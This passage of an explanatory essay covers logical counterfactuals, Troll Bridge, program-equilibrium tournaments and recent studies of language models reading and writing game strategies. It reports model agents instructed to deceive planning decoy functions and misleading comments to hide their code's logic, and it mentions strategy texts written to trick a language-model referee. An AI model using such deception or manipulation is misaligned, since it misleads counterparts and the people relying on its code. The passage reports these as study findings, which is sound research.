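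Abram Demski raised a more serious objection in the same discussion. Suppose an agent has chosen between a left and a right path many times, and going left has always paid 10 and going right 5. A program that would still go right must be strange, and a world that contains it may be strange in other ways too. If rewards in such worlds vary a lot, some of those worlds will be very good. The agent might then go right because it is lucky in the worlds where it goes right. Demski suggests it could keep going right about one time in ten forever, although he admits he is guessing at how such an agent would reason.

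Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are stranger still, because they require an agent built to get the most money to imagine that going right earns the most. It is easier to imagine that the agent has some other goal, or no consistent goal. This is a fair comparison, but it doesn't remove Demski's worry, because an imagined world can be consistent and still be a bad guide to the choice the agent actually faces.

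A similar worry applies to EDT. In the termite example, the agent pays because paying would be good news. Taylor expects policy-dependent source code to have much in common with EDT, since on both views what sort of agent one is varies with one's choice.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, tests all these answers. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", and that is worth -10. In the simplest version, the troll does this if Peano arithmetic, which the agent uses to reason, is inconsistent. The agent takes the act with the highest provable payoff and wades if there is a tie. It reasons as follows:

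1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays -10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. From its code, it would do this only if it had also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. Peano arithmetic would then have proved two different payoffs for an act that the agent takes, so it would be inconsistent.
4. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and crossing would pay -10.
5. So if it's provable that crossing pays -10, then crossing does pay -10. By Löb's theorem, this is provable.

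The agent wades through the stream, certain that the bridge would have blown up. That certainty bothers Demski. He doesn't object to the decision to wade, since the agent can't prove that its own reasoning is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

In a second version, this certainty leads to a clear mistake. The agent weighs probabilities, and plays chicken by taking any act to which it assigns probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar proof makes the agent certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses. It refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion, because it never weighs that loss against a likely gain of 10. Experience may not help, since one type of learning agent can cross safely many times, then discover the proof and stop. Making the agent occasionally cross at random doesn't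 solve the problem, because the troll blows up the bridge in that case too.

A commenter defended the agent, arguing that it was right to expect a bad outcome from crossing because it would first have had to prove itself consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replied with an example from chess. A player who assumes that only a madman would make a certain move will reject it without working out where it leads, and the move may look mad only because the player always rejects it.

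Proof-based agents that don't play chicken can fall for the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, while those that do are vulnerable to the one in Troll Bridge. Policy-dependent source code is not a sure solution. Taylor concedes that the result depends on which alternative program the agent imagines, because a program with a special exception that makes it cross would be crossing for a dumb reason. Demski considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard to solve and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

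### Learning instead of proving

Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Taylor, proposed an agent that doesn't know its own code at the start and learns how its choices relate to the world. It considers many hypotheses, each of which allows a range of possible environments. Under each hypothesis, it rates a policy by how well the policy would do in the worst environment allowed. Among the hypotheses that fit its experience, it acts on the one whose best policy has the highest rating.

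Such an agent can also learn that a certain program always predicts its acts correctly. In repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem, it could find that the opaque box is full whenever it takes one box and empty whenever it takes both. "My code is A" is then another regularity, that the agent does whatever A returns. The agent only has to compare policies, expecting a different prediction for each, and never has to imagine A returning something else.

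Kosoy thinks this approach essentially solves the problem of counterfactuals, and says that it behaves like UDT in all Newcomb-like situations. Taylor thought the two proposals were similar because in both the agent starts with laws that observation can refute, rather than with its own code. Learning is most convincing when the agent faces the same kind of problem many times. An agent that meets a predictor only once has to rely on its initial hypotheses and what it has learned elsewhere.

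### The reader's side

Alice doesn't face this puzzle when she reads the code of Bob's robot. She isn't choosing the robot's output, so she never has to suppose that the code returns something it doesn't. If she proves that the robot will take the $10, her proof can't affect what the robot does unless the robot learns of it.

Alice may also be able to prove things that the robot can't. A robot that plays chicken can't use its own axioms to prove that it won't take the $5. If she assumes that those axioms are sound, she can follow Slepnev's argument and predict that the robot will take the $10. For robots that don't play chicken, she can use Benson-Tilsen's method if she knows the payoffs and the search order.

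Alice may still want to know what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, for example to judge whether Bob designed it well. She can answer this without contradiction by comparing the robot's program with another that Bob could have written. Players in a program game make the same comparison when they decide what to submit. Under Taylor's proposal, the agent in effect thinks about its own choice as its programmer would. But if Alice is a program herself, she still has to choose her own act, so the puzzle applies to her.

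An outside observer can treat an agent's acts as ordinary evidence about its code. Suppose Alice lends money to one of Bob's robots, which come in two equally common versions, one that repays every loan and one that repays half of them at random. After one repayment, the probability that her robot is the reliable version rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A single default would show that it is the other version.

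Suppose instead that Alice has read the code and concluded that the robot always repays. As in the earlier example, she is 95% confident in each of the four conditions for a certain prediction. If the robot then keeps her money, at least one condition must have failed. There is about a 53% chance that the robot was running different code from what she read, because Bob had swapped it or somebody had rewritten it. Otherwise, she was wrong about the robot's inputs or about what it would do with them.

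## What has happened when actual programs read each other?

In 2013, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, entered programs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament where each program received its opponent's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry in the programming language Scheme. In Python, it would look roughly like this:

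```
def sample_entry(opponent_source):
    if run(opponent_source, cooperatebot_source) == "C":
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Like TitForTatBot, the sample entry runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result, so it never tests how the opponent responds to the sample entry's own code. An opponent that cooperates only with CooperateBot's exact text would pass the test and then defect against the sample entry. If the opponent never returns an answer, the sample entry won't either, unless something interrupts the simulation.

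### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, some fairly intricate. Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points, ahead of two programs with 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random, and the winner favoured defection.

The payoffs used in earlier sections help explain why a random program might do well. Suppose it cooperates 40% of the time. Against an opponent that runs it once and copies the result, the program gets 0.8 on average, while DefectBot gets 0. Against CooperateBot it gets 2.6, not much less than DefectBot's 3. It also can't get stuck analysing its opponent.

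In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) takes the result as a sign that the entrants' attempts to analyse code failed badly. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The three leaders finished within three points of each other and played randomly, so a rerun could have changed their order. A program's score also depends on which other programs enter.

A second tournament in 2014 made simulation easier. Glass explains that the organisers built in a protected way to run an opponent's code, to avoid endless chains of simulations. *Followup to: Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* reports that eleven bots entered. They played an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two bots meet for many rounds, and could simulate each other before moving. One entrant, AnderBot, didn't simulate its opponents. It cooperated on the first turn and played tit for tat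 for the next ten. In an iterated game, a bot can punish a defection in a later round, so it has less need to read its opponent's code.

Programmers in these tournaments had to write code that could analyse other code, including code written to analyse theirs. Glass suggests that an entrant today would instead have the program send the opponent's source to an AI system and act on the system's summary.

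### Can language models predict programs?

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, including source code, can predict a program's behaviour from its code. The test, called SPARC, uses 239 programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them use random numbers. A model reads a program and answers yes or no to whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the correct answers by running the programs.

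They tested twelve models: o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, Mistral Small, and three versions of Qwen 2.5. To check that the models weren't relying on helpful names, they also removed all comments and hid the strategies' names, then replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. The last four in the table were told to reason step by step, which o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 do anyway.

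| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | Nearly all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot. Mistral Small was right about the original code 79.7% of the time when it reasoned first, but only 40.2% of the time, worse than a coin toss, when it had to answer immediately. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

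The models were significantly less accurate on programs that use random numbers. Some questions about these programs have no reliable answer. For example, a program that defects with probability 5% in each round cooperates ten times in a row about 60% of the time. If the researchers ran it once to find the correct answer, even a perfect reader would be right only about 60% of the time.

Whether 88% accuracy is enough depends on how the reader will use the prediction. In the trust game, Alice should lend only if the probability that Bob's robot will repay is above 5/6, or about 83%. Suppose half of all robots repay, and a model correctly classifies 88% of those that repay and 88% of those that don't. If the model predicts that Bob's robot will repay, there is an 88% chance that the robot will, so Alice should lend. If only 30% of robots repay, the same prediction implies a chance of about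 76%, so she should not.

SPARC is also easier than a program game in one important respect. Its programs respond only to the moves in the game, not to code, so the reader never has to predict a program that is predicting the reader. The models may also have seen the library, or discussions of its strategies, during training. Replacing the names makes a famous strategy harder to recognise, but the structure of the code stays the same.

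### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model each described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds. Before the next stage, each copy could read the other's last program and the history of play. The programs also received each other's current code when they ran. The researchers repeated the process ten times for each pairing.

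The experiments used two games. The first was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The second was the Coin Game, in which two players, each assigned a colour, move around a small grid that contains a red coin and a blue coin. A player earns one point for collecting either coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two.

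Each copy of the model had one of three instructions. All three told it to maximise its score, but the cooperative version added that it should avoid deceiving or harming its opponent, and the deceptive version that it could mislead its opponent where this was useful. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared each new program with the opponent's previous one and classified the strategy:

- Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' strategies. They sometimes copied their opponents' methods but rarely tried to exploit them.
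- Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and were the only ones to use feints (programs designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency.
- Agents that only maximised their score used a mixture of defence and exploitation.

All three types did best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents to some degree, but only moderately.

The programs read their opponents' code mostly in the first stage. After that, they relied more on their opponents' past moves, although the models that wrote them still reacted to the opponent's previous program. GPT-4o judged that there was no such reaction in only 9.9% of cases. Over time, the programs became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, as the models settled on variants of tit for tat, but more complicated in the Coin Game.

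One deceptive agent in the Coin Game shows the uses and limits of reading old code. It noticed that its opponent's previous program always headed for a coin by a simple rule, so it planned a program that would try each of its own moves, work out the opponent's reply, and choose the move with the best result. It planned to disguise this with a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move` and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of the simple rule. Most of the planned deception is missing from the finished program, which contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and a careful reader can see the look-ahead in its last few lines.

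The program also relies on a copy of the rule its opponent followed in the previous stage, instead of reading the opponent's current code. Its prediction could therefore have been wrong if the opponent had since changed the rule.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the same kind of population model as Duclaux and colleagues to see which type of agent would spread. In the Coin Game, agents that only maximised their score took over the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. They suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit for tat is easy to write as a program, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about positions and movement.

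A separate experiment tested whether programs can recognise similar programs that aren't exact copies, which CliqueBot can't do. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar opponents. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, 85.5% of moves were cooperative. After a round of mutual cooperation, the programs cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions suggested ways to judge an opponent's code, such as counting the words for cooperation and defection, and recommended a fallback such as tit for tat when the result was unclear. Two programs that only played tit for tat would cooperate just as reliably, so the experiment doesn't establish that the programs cooperated because they were similar.

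### Strategies in plain English

Glass replaces the programs with strategies written as short texts in ordinary language. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, the dictator has 60 units of money and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps everything. A language model reads both players' strategies and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. Each strategy plays as dictator against every strategy, including itself, so nine strategies produce 81 decisions.

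A player who receives v units scores ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A dictator who keeps everything scores 4.11, while sharing gives each player 3.43. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.6 as referee.

| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
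| Mirror | Recipients that would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative recipients that aren't overly generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Recipients that would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Recipients that follow a norm of reciprocity | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Recipients that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Recipients whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
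| Intelligence | Recipients whose decisions depend on the other's strategy | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. For each strategy below the top three, another in the table does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry share with Mirror and with copies of themselves, but they take everything from each other because they treat Generous differently. Cooperation coalition punishes Generous for rewarding selfish players, while Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. In Glass's population model, when selection is strong, about 80% of random starting mixtures end with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each making up a third of the population. In the other 20%, Cooperation coalition almost disappears and Generous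 survives because Chivalry protects it.

These results depend on the scoring. If each player's score were the money they received, sharing would produce 30 + 30 = 60 points in total, the same as taking everything, so cooperation would create no gain. Glass finds that cooperation wins whenever sharing gives each player more than half the score for taking everything, and selfishness wins when sharing gives less.

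### What does vagueness do to prediction?

A strategy written in English can be interpreted in different ways, whereas a Python program means the same thing on any computer that runs Python correctly. Glass had two more models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, repeat all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original referee on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78, and the two agreed with each other on 76.

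The referees disagreed only about borderline wording, such as whether Intelligence, which treats players differently depending on their strategies, follows a norm of reciprocity. A few such decisions can change who wins, because one extra share is worth 3.43 points to the recipient and only 0.05 points separate first and second place. If Chivalry had shared with Cooperation coalition, for example, Mirror would have lost.

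A person reading the text may not be able to foresee the decision, even when the referees agree. Conditional cooperator took everything from Generous, presumably because a player that shares with everyone isn't reciprocating. Another reader might reasonably have taken Conditional cooperator's text as an instruction to share.

When Mirror meets its own copy, the text doesn't determine the outcome. Each copy shares if the other would share, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with the rule. Two copycat programs would run each other forever. The referee decides that they share, and Glass defends this reading on the grounds that whoever writes such a rule probably wants to cooperate. When explaining another decision involving Mirror, the referee compared the rule to tit for tat and concluded that it was cooperative. A different referee could have both copies take and still follow the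 text equally well.

To predict an agent of this kind, a reader therefore needs to know both the strategy's text and which model will interpret it. The intended model may not always interpret the text. In eight cases, Claude Fable 5's safety filters flagged Chivalry's harmless text as a cybersecurity risk, and an older model made those decisions instead.

A player could also try to manipulate the interpreter. A commenter on an earlier call for entries, *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, predicted that the most successful strategies would be texts that trick the language model into favouring them. The reply was that a person reviews the entries and rejects clear attempts at this. The commenter also suggested using programs instead, but was told that this had proved unworkable, because a program complex enough to analyse others is too difficult for them to analyse. The published results therefore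 show only how well a language model interprets honest descriptions, not how well it would cope with hostile ones.

### Agents made of numbers

Many learning systems consist of adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of readable instructions. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a simple case where each player has a single parameter. If Alice's parameter is a and Bob's is b, their programs cooperate with probabilities

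S(a + γb) for Alice and S(b + γa) for Bob

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number γ measures how strongly each program responds to the other player's parameter. When γ is 0, neither program takes any account of the other.

Each player learns selfishly by repeatedly adjusting their own parameter in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Suppose both parameters start at 0, so both programs cooperate half the time, and Alice considers raising hers by 0.04. Near 0, S rises by about a quarter of any increase in x, so:

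1. Alice's program cooperates about 0.01 more often. In the prisoner's dilemma used in earlier sections, cooperating costs her 1, so she loses 0.01.
2. Bob's program responds by cooperating about 0.01γ more often. His cooperation is worth 3 to her, so she gains 0.03γ.
3. Raising her parameter pays if 0.03γ is greater than 0.01, which means that γ must be above 1/3.

Below 1/3, both players learn to defect. Above it, they start learning to cooperate, although each still cares only about their own payoff. The condition is the same as for translucent players, who should cooperate if the chance of detection is at least 1/3. In a general symmetric game, let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S₀ for cooperating with a defector. As long as R + T - P - S₀ is positive, the threshold is

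γ* = (T + P - R - S₀) / (R + T - P - S₀)

With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, this gives 3/7, or about 0.43. Todorov and colleagues ran the learning process in four games and found that the change from defection to cooperation happened close to the predicted value each time.

Learning to cooperate doesn't guarantee that cooperation is stable. Todorov and colleagues limit each player's parameter to between -5 and 5. When γ is 0.7, which is above the threshold of 3/7, a player can still gain by moving away from full cooperation. If both parameters are at 5 and Alice lowers hers to -4.6, her program cooperates only 25% of the time. Bob's still cooperates 86% of the time, because it was so close to certain cooperation that even a large change has a limited effect. Alice's payoff rises from 3 to almost 4. When γ is 1.5, Bob's program responds strongly enough to make full cooperation an equilibrium.

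In these experiments, the players can't change how their programs respond to each other. Alice, for example, can't set γ to 0 for her own program and ignore Bob's parameter. In a further experiment, Todorov and colleagues used a small neural network to control the response, and the players learned its settings too. The players cooperated if they started with a strong response to each other, but not reliably if they started with none, so they may fail to develop mutual sensitivity unless somebody builds it in. The model also assumes that each program has full access to the other's parameters, and its programs are far simpler than modern AI systems.

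### Answering code with code

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem of reading parameters by having agents write their policies as ordinary code. In their method, o4-mini reads the other agent's program and writes a program in reply. The system runs the two programs together, gives the model any errors and the resulting payoffs, and lets it revise its program several times. Then the agents swap roles. The language model reads the opponent's code beforehand and the finished program doesn't read it, so the reply may be out of date if the other agent later changes its program.

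They tried this on three small games where both agents always get the same payoff. In one of them, the Climbing Game, the payoffs are as follows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | -30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents settled on 11 each straight away, and found the best outcome just as quickly in the other two games. But their success may have had little to do with reading code. Two copies of the same model could reach 11 by picking the highest number in the table, without looking at each other's programs. Giving the best reply to the other agent's last program can lead to a worse outcome. If the column agent starts with column 3, the row agent chooses row 3, the column agent switches to column 2, the row agent moves to row 2, and they stay there with 7 each.

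The method was less reliable in a game where two agents move around a grid and must pick up food together. Some runs came close to the best possible score, but average performance varied a lot and fell in the later stages. At some steps, the model produced programs that didn't run. Lin and colleagues chose the best pair of programs from the whole process and acknowledge that the results aren't yet stable. Since the agents shared the same goal in these tests, neither had any reason to write misleading code.

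### Would it work between strangers?

In most of these experiments, the reader of the code had a lot in common with its writer. Kimi K2 read programs by Kimi K2, and o4-mini read programs by o4-mini. A model may find its own code easy to predict because it would have written the same thing. Alice's model may do worse with code by Bob's model if the two have different habits. Glass's three referees agreed even though one came from a different company, which is some evidence against this worry. But all three had learned from large amounts of human writing, in which a rule like Mirror's usually signals a wish to cooperate. Their agreement on short, honest texts also doesn't show that models from different companies would understand each other's long programs equally well.

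The researchers also guaranteed that the code or text was authentic, so an agent could mislead a reader only through the code itself. This left out the simplest way to cheat, which is to show one program and run another.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues noted that this kind of work lacked practical applications. Experiments since then haven't changed that. Reading an unfamiliar program was a serious obstacle in 2013, and language models have made it much easier, but the experiments are still games that researchers set up and ran themselves, with points at stake instead of money. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't use formal proofs in their experiments, and they leave open whether a machine-checked proof could show that code written by language models is safe.
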